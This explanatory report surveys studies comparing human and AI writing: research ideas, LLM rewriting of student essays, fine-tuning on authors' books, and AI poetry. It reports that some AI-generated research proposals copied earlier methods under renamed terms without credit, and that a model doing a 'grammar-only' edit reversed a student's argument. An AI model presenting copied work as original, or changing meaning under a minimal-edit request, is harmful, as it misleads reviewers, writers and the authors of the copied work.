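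| Mean score (1 to 10) | Human idea, as proposal | Human idea, carried out | AI idea, as proposal | AI idea, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's scores fell by one to two points on every measure, while the human scores hardly changed except for the overall score. The difference between the AI and human changes is statistically significant on all four measures. The final scores favour the human ideas, but with only 43 ideas that lead could be due to chance. It is clear, however, that the AI lost the advantage it had at the proposal stage.

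One AI proposal had scored high on excitement partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a human study in this way and no human ideas did, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions. The larger cause seems to be that reviewers of finished work could examine the results, baselines and rigour of the experiments, whereas reviewers of proposals had often assumed that the method would succeed.

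Copying is harder still to detect. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI and told them to presume plagiarism and search for its source. Thirty-six were new proposals generated with the original study's code, four were examples published by Si and colleagues, and ten came from another system, The AI Scientist. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the experts found that the method matched earlier work one to one or borrowed a large part of it without credit, and the earlier work's authors agreed. The total rises to 18 if it includes cases where those authors could not be reached.

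Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One, a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is, followed a 2023 paper step by step but renamed its terms, so a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The blind reviewers gave it an overall score of 6, which on their form meant marginally good enough for a major conference, and gave the human proposal shown alongside it 5.5. Reviewers could search for related work, and they linked to existing papers in 80 of the 298 reviews, but nobody had told them to expect copying.

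If reviewers had spotted copying in 24% of the AI's proposals and given each of those a 3 for novelty, the score for ideas with very similar predecessors, the AI's average would have dropped from 5.64 to about 5.0, close to the human 4.84. This rough calculation favors the human proposals, because Gupta and Pruthi did not have the experts search them for copying in the same way. Reviewers described some human ideas as small changes to known methods, so the human rate is probably not zero. People told to look for plagiarism may also find too much of it, although the source authors' confirmation makes this less likely.

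Rewriting both texts in one style does nothing about either problem. It may make copying harder to find, since a paraphrase no longer shares the source's wording.

### When a language model does the rewriting

AI text is already much like what a language model writes, so a model's rewrite changes human text more. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured how much models change human writing, using 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their first drafts after an expert commented on them. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same drafts with the same comments.

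The students' own revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many directions. All three models changed it more and moved the essays in a common direction, into a region that contained no human essays. This happened even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. With minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, whereas students rarely changed the share of any part of speech by more than 5%.

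Some of the changes reversed an argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. A reviewer scoring the paragraph's reasoning would mark the student down for the model's mistake.

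Rewriting can also help the human texts. Readers in the questionnaire study described earlier marked down human texts with typos and unfinished sentences, and normalisation would repair both. Well-written human texts can lose more. One student joked that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*, and Gemini, asked to expand the passage, turned this into a remark about "futuristic fiction" becoming "a tangible reality". Whether normalisation favours the human text or the AI text therefore depends on how well the people wrote, and a researcher cannot know the direction in advance.

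AI editing may not make human text look like AI text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human documents, AI documents and about 273,000 AI-edited versions of human documents on 14 features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. AI-generated text had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of words than human text. Editing raised the variety only slightly and made the spread less even. Given one edited and one generated text, a simple classifier using the 14 features would pick out the generated one 98% of the time. It would tell an edited text from a human one 80% of the time.

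Other measures show the opposite. EditLens, software that analyzes the text itself instead of counting features, distinguished edited text from human text better than from generated text. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), AI judges rated how AI-written paragraphs seemed, from 0 to 10. Human paragraphs averaged 3.47, AI-edited ones 6.85 and wholly generated ones 8.44, so editing moved the average about two-thirds of the way from the human score to the generated one. The experiment had only 34 to 39 paragraphs of each kind, and the judges disagreed a good deal.

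Together, these studies suggest that a model's editing leaves distinctive traces in a text. A normalised human text may seem AI-written to a judge and still differ from what an AI would have written. But Shan and colleagues edited only human documents. Normalisation also rewrites the AI's text, which might bring the two closer together.

Researchers can reduce the imbalance by asking the human writers to approve the rewritten versions of their own texts, which would be a stronger check than a researcher's reading. They could also have a human editor do the rewriting, or split it among several different models, so that no single model's habits affect every text.

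### Signs of origin that survive

Si and colleagues' rewriter did not change the names of methods, which can reveal whether an idea came from an AI. The AI ideas that researchers later carried out included "Adaptive Semantic Masking", "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" and "Differential Confidence Mapping", while the human ones included "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge". A simple classifier that Gupta and Pruthi trained on the words in titles separated AI proposals from published human papers with 94.2% accuracy. Titles of proposals may differ from titles of finished papers, so the accuracy may not be exactly the same for Si and colleagues' proposals. Still, a reviewer who had noticed the pattern could have guessed the source of many proposals from their titles.

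The kind of idea can also show whether a human or an AI proposed it, even when both are written in the same format. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) put 11,683 ideas from published papers into a plain format of motivation and method. They then had nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both from 2026), propose ideas in that format from the same earlier literature. The researchers checked an AI annotator against human judgments and used it to label each idea. Depending on the model, between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

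Suppose a judge knew only that the AI's ideas were more often connecting ideas, and attributed the connecting idea to the AI whenever a pair contained just one. That judge would be right in about 68% to 76% of pairs. The true difference may be smaller, because the prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages connections, and the human ideas had all passed peer review. Normalisation should not remove this sign, because it is part of the idea, so judges can still score well above 50% after a successful normalisation.

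Repeated rewriting makes human and AI text harder to tell apart, at least for software. In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) took 846 computer science papers published between 2017 and 2021 and had AI models propose their own solutions to the same problems. A model summarised each human and AI idea in three paragraphs, then paraphrased it four times, switching between plain, brief and technical versions. The researchers tested how well twelve classifiers could tell the sources apart at each stage. The average score, on a scale where guessing gives about 50, fell from 87 after the summary to 73, 65, 61 and 58 after each successive paraphrase.

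The first figure is the most relevant to normalisation in practice, because researchers rewrite texts only once. The classifiers still did very well after one pass. Some of the later decline may reflect lost content. The largest losses came when the model rewrote ideas for a general audience and left out technical detail, so there was less information for attributing them.

No published study appears to have had people judge the same human and AI texts both before and after normalising them. Shahriar and colleagues come closest, but they took their first measurements after the texts had already been rewritten once, and they used no human judges. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) changed only the AI text. Its annotators chose among human text, ordinary AI text and AI text from a prompt meant to make it more human-like, and preferred the human text in about half of the cases. Without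 a before-and-after comparison, it is unknown whether Si and colleagues' rewriting enlarged or reduced the AI's lead in novelty. They could have found out by randomly giving some reviewers the original proposals and others the rewritten ones.

### Where style is part of the work

The main objection to normalisation comes from literature. Line breaks, rhythm and sound are as much a part of a poem as what it states, so rewriting it in a standard style produces a different and usually worse text. The Queneau experiment, published as *The human-authorship halo* (2025), is the extreme case because its readers judged style alone. After normalisation, they would have been choosing between two near-identical accounts of the same bus incident. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), faithfulness to an author's style was one of the two things readers judged. The researchers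 changed the AI's style by training models on the author's books, which left the human text untouched.

The objection is right about poems and fiction, but not about every comparison. Normalisation is sound if the rewriter keeps the content intact and the answer to the judges' question doesn't depend on wording. Style can only distract judges who are deciding whether an idea is new, a dose of medicine is safe or an argument is valid.

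Whether a text can be rewritten without spoiling the comparison depends on what the judges must decide. Researchers could rewrite the physicians' and chatbots' replies to patients in one style if specialists were rating medical accuracy. If patients were rating empathy, they would credit the physician with the rewriter's warm phrases, and the result would be meaningless. Similarly, rewriting an argument preserves its validity but may make it less persuasive.

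The template and a strict prompt preserve much of what matters in a research proposal, though rewriting may remove some of the evidence of clear thinking that the original writing gave. Reviewers still complained that the AI's proposals were vague about how to carry them out, because the rewriter was instructed not to add missing details.

A researcher could have two stories summarised in one style and ask readers which plot is better. That would test the plots fairly, but a story with a dull plot can still be the better story. If the study compares the writing itself, the researcher can standardise only what the author did not choose, such as the typeface.

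## What changes when training removes the AI's recognisable style?

Researchers who want to compare the writing itself can change how the AI writes instead of normalising both texts. One way is fine-tuning, or training an existing language model further on a narrower set of examples, such as one author's books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, October 2025, revised March 2026) used fine-tuning to test whether AI could compete with the authors whose books it had learned from, a question that matters in copyright lawsuits.

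### One scene, several writers

The researchers chose one passage by each of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Ernest Hemingway, and prepared a summary of what happens in it. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* covers a phone call with a distracted friend, the purchase of a video recorder on 11 September 2001, and footage of a woman leaping from a burning tower. Human and AI writers both had to turn that summary into about 250 words in Moshfegh's style. Excerpts were not supposed to exceed 450 words, and the writers had to keep to the length of the original. These rules prevented a better plot or a much longer text from deciding the comparison.

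Nearly all of the 28 writers were students or graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts at $75 each. They had no time limit and worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and the summary of the scene. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

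The researchers then bought the books of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works, leaving out the passage that the copy would have to imitate. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author.

The 28 writers were also the expert judges, but none judged their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK. In the quality test, judges saw one human and one AI excerpt, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In the style test, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style and voice. Three experts and about twenty lay judges read each pair, producing 10,920 judgments, 1,440 of them from experts.

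### The reversal

The published odds ratios divide the AI excerpt's odds of being chosen by the human excerpt's. Because every vote for one excerpt is a vote against the other, the ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds. An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means that the AI excerpt's odds were 1.37 to 1, so it won 58% of the time. The table gives both odds ratios and win rates, with the win rates for prompted AI averaged over the three models.

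| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: win rate | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Lay judges, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Lay judges, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the AI was only prompted, experts strongly preferred the human excerpts. Lay judges thought the AI's excerpts were better written but had no clear preference on style. After fine-tuning, both groups chose the AI's excerpts more often for both writing quality and style.

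The size of the change depends on which results are compared. The prompted figures cover three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned figures cover one model and 30 authors. For GPT-4o alone, the win rate for quality among experts rose from 19% with prompting to 58% after fine-tuning, but among lay judges it rose only from 62% to 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 43% of the experts' votes on quality with prompting alone, and chance could explain the gap from 50%. If Claude had been the only model prompted, the reversal would have been much smaller.

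Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also compared prompting and fine-tuning author by author, so that differences between authors did not affect the result. Fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on style for 29 of the 30 authors, by a median of 34 percentage points, and on quality for 24, by a median of 13 points. Lay judges cast seven-eighths of those votes, so the figures mostly reflect their judgments.

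After fine-tuning, the experts usually agreed on which excerpt was better, so their 58% for quality reflects a mix of pairs that the AI clearly won and pairs that it clearly lost. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.41 to 0.67 for their quality judgments. A kappa of 0.67 implies that all three experts chose the same excerpt in about three-quarters of pairs, compared with one-quarter if they had guessed. Lay judges agreed far less, with a kappa of 0.12 for quality after fine-tuning.

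Such close agreement also makes the 58% less certain than it looks. The published range of 52% to 64% accounts for one reader judging many pairs, but not for three readers judging the same pair and tending to vote alike. Roughly accounting for their agreement widens the range to about 49% to 67%. Fine-tuning therefore moved the experts from a clear preference for the human prose to at least an even split, and perhaps to a mild preference for the AI's. On style, 74% of their votes went to the AI, and the range is well above an even split on either calculation.

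Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the same 28 experts with a smaller group of 131 lay judges. They settled each pair by majority vote, which exaggerates a lead. Before fine-tuning, experts preferred the human excerpt in 83% of pairs by this method, but in about 73% of individual votes. After fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and lay judges, and concluded that fine-tuning makes AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers". However, the larger group of lay judges favoured the AI more than the experts did. No one asked the judges which excerpt came from an AI, and their steady preference for the AI's style is evidence that they could perceive a difference.

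### What the judges praised and disliked

Judges had to explain each choice in a few sentences, with quotations from the excerpts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly rewarded writing that was fluent, organised and easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for very long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against the lay judges' 79, and pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective and whether an image was concrete, and marked down prose that explained what a reader could infer.

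The experts often criticised prompted AI for repetition and vagueness. Gemini's imitation of the essayist Roxane Gay described its narrator as a "mess of contradictions", a "kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions" and a "jumble of contradictions". One expert lost count of how often the excerpt repeated the idea without giving an example. All three experts preferred the human excerpt, in which the narrator is on a subway platform, notices a rat and later compares herself to it.

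After fine-tuning, some of the praise was for the kind of detail that the prompted excerpts had lacked. In an imitation of George Saunders, an assassin sits in a parked car eating Lorna Doone biscuits while he justifies to God his plan to kill the premier. An expert thought the biscuits and the prayer gave the man a character, and that the human version read like a political manifesto. Experts and lay judges could still disagree. The fine-tuned imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte was full of internet slang, such as "turbocharged Like button". An expert took this as a sign of an authentic voice, while a lay judge found the excerpt hard to follow and preferred the plainer human one.

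People cannot always say what moved them, so these reasons are only a guide to what caused their preferences. Twenty-one of the writers later learned in interviews that they had preferred some AI excerpts, and several doubted the standards they had used. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more unusual one.

### How much the stock phrases explain

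The researchers attribute the reversal to the loss of the AI's stylistic habits, especially its clichés. Their first evidence is that Pangram, a commercial AI-text classifier, flagged 97% of the prompted AI texts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one text of 30) and none of the human texts. GPTZero, a rival classifier, flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning therefore removed whatever these classifiers respond to.

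To connect this with readers' choices, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt, kept the phrases that two of the researchers agreed were clichés, and calculated cliché density, the share of words these phrases made up. Experts were less likely to choose excerpts with higher Pangram scores. For prompted text, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link, and three measures of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 1.3% and slightly below zero, neither distinguishable from zero.

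These percentages are too small to explain the reversal. If removing the clichés had removed 16.4% of the experts' preference for human writing, prompted AI's win rate for quality would have risen from 27% to about 30%. Removing all three features would have raised it to about 32%, whereas the fine-tuned model reached 58%.

The link between detectability and quality may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Pangram's score works almost as a label for who wrote the text. Pangram gave nearly every human text a score close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI text a score close to 1. Going from a score of 0 to 1 lowered the experts' log-odds for quality by 2.01, and going from a human text to a prompted AI text lowered them by 2.02. The "detectability" effect is therefore largely the experts' preference for human writing, and gives no independent evidence that they disliked the AI text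 because it was recognisable.

The near-zero figure after fine-tuning is also weak evidence, because Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned texts and the scores hardly varied. For a fine-tuned text with a score of 0.9, the estimated chance of an expert choosing it ranges from 37% to 89%. Experts might still have disliked recognisable AI prose as much as before, but they had almost none to judge.

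The lay judges' results are the clearest evidence that removing clichés was not the main reason fine-tuning helped the AI. These judges did not mark prompted AI text down for being recognisable, and they slightly favoured it on quality. Removing a feature they did not penalise should not have helped the AI, yet its win rate among them rose after fine-tuning. For GPT-4o, the rise was 8 points for quality and 28 for style.

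Fine-tuning may have removed some AI habits that the researchers did not measure. In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), an interview from the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI), Dhillon lists over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and an unearned smoothness as the habits that bothered experts most. A count of clichés would pick up the metaphors but not the over-explanation or the smoothness. The researchers could be right about AI habits in this wider sense, though their measurements support only a small part of the claim.

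But training also taught the model how each author writes, and this probably explains much of the rise in the style test. The results for single authors suggest that voice and quality are partly separate. Judges chose the fine-tuned imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro 94% of the time for style but only 49% of the time for quality. For Tulathimutte, they chose the imitation 18% of the time for style and 56% for quality. Across the 30 authors, win rates for quality ranged from 49% to 93%. Losing the recognisable AI style cannot account for those differences, because Pangram classified all but one of the texts as human.

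Dhillon partly attributes the Tulathimutte result to his having published few books, which left little text for training. But Dhillon's own study found almost no relation between the amount of training text and the AI's win rate across the 30 authors. Dhillon also suggests that Tulathimutte's abrupt changes of tone and transgressive humour are hard to copy. This explanation fits the data better, but it is based on only one author.

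The experiment cannot separate the effect of gaining an author's voice from the effect of losing the AI's usual habits, because fine-tuning changed both. The researchers could have added a model fine-tuned on literary books by other authors. If that model had done as well on quality as the ones trained on the author in question, the general effect of literary training would be the better explanation, whereas a much worse result would have favoured the author's own voice.

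*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) warns against comparing fine-tuned models with chat models when they also differ in design, training data, prompting and human intervention. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon avoided some of these differences by using GPT-4o for both, but the prompts and the treatment of the finished text still differed.

### The terms of the contest

The researchers gave the fine-tuned AI an advantage by having GPT-4o correct grammar, typos, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies in its excerpts before the judges saw them. They don't report correcting the human excerpts, and at least one contained the misspelling "fanatasizing". They also replaced AI excerpts that left out part of the scene or repeated the author's own words with newly generated ones. Earlier experiments found that typos lower quality ratings, so the corrections may have raised the AI's win rate,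 though a few small errors are unlikely to explain a 39-point change among experts.

The human writers also saw only 20 passages by each author, while the fine-tuned models trained on each author's whole body of work. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. This imbalance matters most for the style test, in which judges compared each excerpt with the original. The writers chose which authors to imitate, though, so some may have known the books well. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that writers with MFA training may not be very good at imitation, which is different from writing in one's own voice.

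The AI also did not compete with the 50 authors themselves. The researchers left out the original passages because judges might have read them before or found them online. The study therefore shows that a model trained on Han Kang's books can write a better imitation of her than a talented student working from 20 passages, but not that readers would prefer the model's writing to hers.

The AI also did not have to invent anything, because it received the characters, the events and their order from a passage by an accomplished author. Its own plots might have looked less human than its prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this with stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as an AI's in 98% of a small sample. Giving the AI its content removed this clue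 and any advantage the human writers might have had in thinking of a better story.

### Longer works and newer models

The writer Ben Mauk's main objection to the study is that it tested 450-word excerpts, while readers buy books. He argues that clarity and simple rhetorical devices may impress readers more in an isolated paragraph than in a longer work, where the paragraph has to serve the whole. He doubts that AI can keep track of characters, motives and clues across many scenes without a person directing it. He wrongly writes that lay judges also preferred the human texts before fine-tuning, but this error does not affect his objection. A writer in the interviews similarly observed that with short pieces out of context, the first reaction often takes over, which favours smoother prose.

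Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon agree that their models could not write a coherent novel unaided. They chose excerpts partly for that reason, and partly because a writer has to sustain voice and style throughout a longer work. In the UMSI interview, Dhillon says he expects models to imitate voice in books before they can write a strong novel from beginning to end. He thinks it more likely that a writer would edit and redirect the model scene by scene. Comparing such a book with a human-written one would no longer be a comparison between a person and an AI, because a person would have shaped both texts.

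Results from 2024 models are also weak evidence of what current models can do with a prompt. Evidence from 2026 is scattered, and most of it still favours human writers. *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for storytellers, says readers have found unassisted AI stories inferior to human ones, but that newer models seem to be improving. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), participants spent about four hours on each book and often preferred the human translation. Their comments mention problems with phrasing, context and voice. As in the imitation task, the author supplied the content, but these readers saw far more than 450 words.

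*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison with a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scripts with and without a library of writing skills drawn from twenty novels, and five readers compared these scripts with human ones.

| Sonnet 4.6 against human scripts | Readers chose the AI | No preference | Readers chose the human script |
|---|---|---|---|
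| Without the skill library | 9 | 9 | 57 |
| With the skill library | 21 | 7 | 47 |

The library more than doubled the AI's wins, but readers still chose the human script in 47 of 75 judgments. When they did, they complained most often about the AI's dialogue. The only professional screenwriter among them, however, preferred the AI's version in 9 of 15 pairs. With only five readers, the trial cannot show whether her taste is unusual. The results suggest that material from good novels also improves a newer model's writing, though the material did not reverse readers' preference the way fine-tuning on a single author did. This does not conflict with the fine-tuning result, because the task and the way the model used the novels were both different.

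The ordinary output of AI models also still has a recognisable style. Desai and colleagues found in December 2026 that Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of texts written entirely by AI, while flagging almost no human text in English. They also collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two years of progress have therefore not removed the recognisable style from these models' ordinary output, whereas fine-tuning on one author's books removed it from GPT-4o's.

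## Why did readers rate AI poems above poems by famous poets?

GPT-4o beat trained imitators after being fine-tuned on an author's collected books. In poetry, ChatGPT running the older GPT-3.5 outscored writers far more famous than those imitators with a one-line prompt. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that result in November 2024 in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*.

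The researchers chose ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer in the fourteenth century to Dorothea Lasky, a living American. The other eight were the English poets Shakespeare, Byron and Samuel Butler, the Americans Emily Dickinson, Walt Whitman, Sylvia Plath and Allen Ginsberg, and the American-born T. S. Eliot. For each poet, they took five poems of under 30 lines from an online database, excluding the poet's ten most popular. They then asked ChatGPT to write short poems in the poet's style and kept the first five it produced. Each of 1,634 American adults read the ten poems for one poet and said whether a person or an AI had written each.

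Readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, slightly worse than guessing, so they must have noticed some differences and misread them. Since everyone saw equal numbers of AI and human poems, this means they called AI poems human about 7 percentage points more often. The five poems they least often took for human were all by human poets. Most readers had little experience of poetry, and 90% read it a few times a year at most. Those with more experience did no better, and having seen a poem before raised the odds of a correct answer by only 6%.

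In a second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 696 people to rate ten poems for overall quality and 13 other qualities, on scales of 1 to 7. They told one group that people had written all the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing. The group told "AI" rated overall quality 0.81 points lower than the group told "human". A Polish experiment, described by Science in Poland, found the same bias with an amateur's simple rhyming poem, which readers rated as less original and less moving when they thought an AI had written it. But in Porter and Machery's experiment, the poems' actual authorship had a slightly larger effect than the labels. The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human ones for overall quality. They also scored higher on every other measure except originality, where the difference was not significant, and their largest lead was for rhythm.

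The second experiment used one poem for each of ten poets, five written by the poets themselves and five by ChatGPT imitating them, so readers never rated an imitation against that poet's own work. The human poems included Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", while ChatGPT's included imitations of Whitman, Plath and Byron. All five AI poems scored above all five human ones for overall quality, so the lead did not depend on a single odd poem, but it could depend on which five human poems were chosen. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reported that people preferred the AI's verse, but the experiment showed this only for these ten poems.

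### How easy verse came to look human

Porter and Machery think that readers with little experience of poetry liked the AI poems more because they found them easier to understand. These readers also expected AI poems to be worse than human ones. On their account, readers therefore concluded that a person had written the poems they liked, and mistook poems that confused them for incoherent AI writing.

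The readers' comments support the idea that the AI poems were easier to understand. In explaining their guesses, readers used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. ChatGPT's imitation of Plath is plainly about sadness, and its imitation of Whitman is about the beauty of nature. Eliot's own poem satirises a newspaper that no longer exists, compares its readers to a field of corn and mentions the French moralist La Rochefoucauld.

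Readers who were told nothing about authorship rated the poems and guessed who wrote each one. The odds that they called a human poem human were about 65% of the odds for an AI poem. Once Porter and Machery adjusted for the ratings, human poems were no longer less likely to be called human. The best predictor of a "human" verdict was how clearly a poem conveyed an image, a theme or a mood. This evidence is only correlational, and readers who suspected early on that a poem was by an AI may have rated it lower for that reason.

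The AI poems had more of the surface cues that could make a poem easy to follow. Every line rhymed in 89% of them, compared with 40% of the human poems. They were also more regular in metre, used easier words and stated their subject outright. Four of the five poems by Chaucer were harder still because they were in the original Middle English.

These habits also appear outside the fifty AI poems in the experiment. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compares 5,760 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 24 forms and styles, with about 3,700 human poems from two American poetry organisations. Four-line stanzas made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas, 60% of GPT-4's and 17% of the human ones. The models also tended to use rhyme, "we" and "our", and words such as "heart", "whisper" and "embrace". When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick about social commentary, it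 wrote five rhyming four-line stanzas.

Porter and Machery partly controlled for form by adjusting the results of their first experiment for length, rhyme, four-line stanzas and use of the first person. Before the adjustment, the odds that readers called a human poem human were 76% of the odds for an AI poem. Afterward they were 83%, which closes about a third of the gap on the statistical model's logarithmic scale. They did not adjust for plain statement or archaic language.

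A fuller test would vary form and authorship separately. Half of the human poems and half of the AI poems would be in rhymed four-line stanzas, and the rest in free verse. All would have modern spelling and similar lengths, and every poet would appear alongside an AI imitation. If Porter and Machery are right, the AI's lead should shrink where the human poem is regular and plain. Readers could also answer a question about each poem's meaning, which would show whether they had failed to understand the poems they attributed to AI.

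### Ernest Davis's objection

The strongest criticism came within days of publication from Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, he argued that the AI poems are bad and easy to tell from the human ones. He found almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the fifty AI poems, and some lines that meant nothing, such as "And felt the world amass". Only the imitations of Shakespeare resembled the poet's own work in form. The rest read to him like the work of a "supremely untalented poet" who knew each author from a one-sentence summary.

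The AI copied some of its verse from the poets it was imitating. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one "Dickinson" poem began with a whole stanza by Dickinson, so readers who called these poems human were arguably right.

Davis then proposed a simple rule: call a poem AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas in which neighbouring or alternate lines rhyme. The rule correctly classifies 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3. Readers had a d′ slightly below zero on the same poems. Davis wrote the rule after studying the collection, which inflates its accuracy, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a 1987 anthology as human. He conjectures that readers would do very well if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind,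 which would be easy to test.

Porter and Machery could reply that they measured what untrained readers do, and that such readers don't know Davis's rule. They also didn't favor the AI by choosing its best poems. Their explanation requires the two kinds of poem to differ, since readers can only misread a difference that exists. Davis accepts that explanation and thinks that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. A poetry professor quoted in University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* suggests that the preference may be a matter of taste. Porter and Machery's reply is a better defense of the experiment than of the title, because "indistinguishable" suggests that the poems have no differences that would reveal their source.

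Davis also thinks that the choice of poets hurt the human poems' ratings. Readers might have given higher ratings to poets with more popular appeal, such as Longfellow, Housman, Kipling or Dorothy Parker. These poets also wrote a good deal of rhymed, regular verse, so including them would probably weaken his rule and might make the human poems harder to tell from the AI's.

Untrained readers preferred easy verse long before AI could write it. Davis recalls an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, published in 1929 as *Practical Criticism*, in which students commented on thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. According to George Orwell, many praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes and were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne. Similarly, in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), Claude 3 Opus sorted 90 poems into good, medium and bad more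 accurately than non-experts did.

### Poems matched for form

*The Pen and the Processor* (Béchard, 2025), a Harvard master's thesis by the novelist Deni Béchard, comes closest to a test with matched form. Béchard took twenty poems from the late eighteenth to the early twentieth century, most of them rhymed, and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. He matched GPT-4's stanza breaks and indents to the original's, because readers might otherwise recognise GPT-4's four-line stanzas. Readers saw both poems together and chose the one they thought was by an AI. He varied how much of the original poem he gave GPT-4, and added poems by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to check that readers could spot an easy case.

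| AI model and what it received | Readers | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: the whole original, to imitate | 40 | 45.6% |
| GPT-4: a detailed description of the original | 45 | 57.9% |
| GPT-4: the subject in six words or fewer, and the length | 50 | 59.2% |
| GPT-2: the number of lines | 20 | 69.3% |

When GPT-4 worked from a description or a subject, readers were right more often than not, even though GPT-4 was a stronger model than the one Porter and Machery used. This fits the idea that rhyme and regularity misled readers in the earlier experiment, since here both poems usually had them. The designs also differed in other ways. Readers here compared two poems side by side, which is easier than judging one poem at a time.

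Accuracy fell back below 50% when GPT-4 closely imitated the original poems. It sometimes reused their words and sentence structures, so the pairs matched in content as well as form. Béchard suggests that the AI versions may still have sounded more contemporary than the originals or been easier to understand, which would again lead readers to take the easier poem for the human one.

In another check, Béchard used a website that strings poetic words and phrases together at random, and readers mistook even this output for the real poet's work in a third of pairs. He did not ask which poems people liked, so his thesis cannot show whether matching the form would also remove the AI's lead in ratings.

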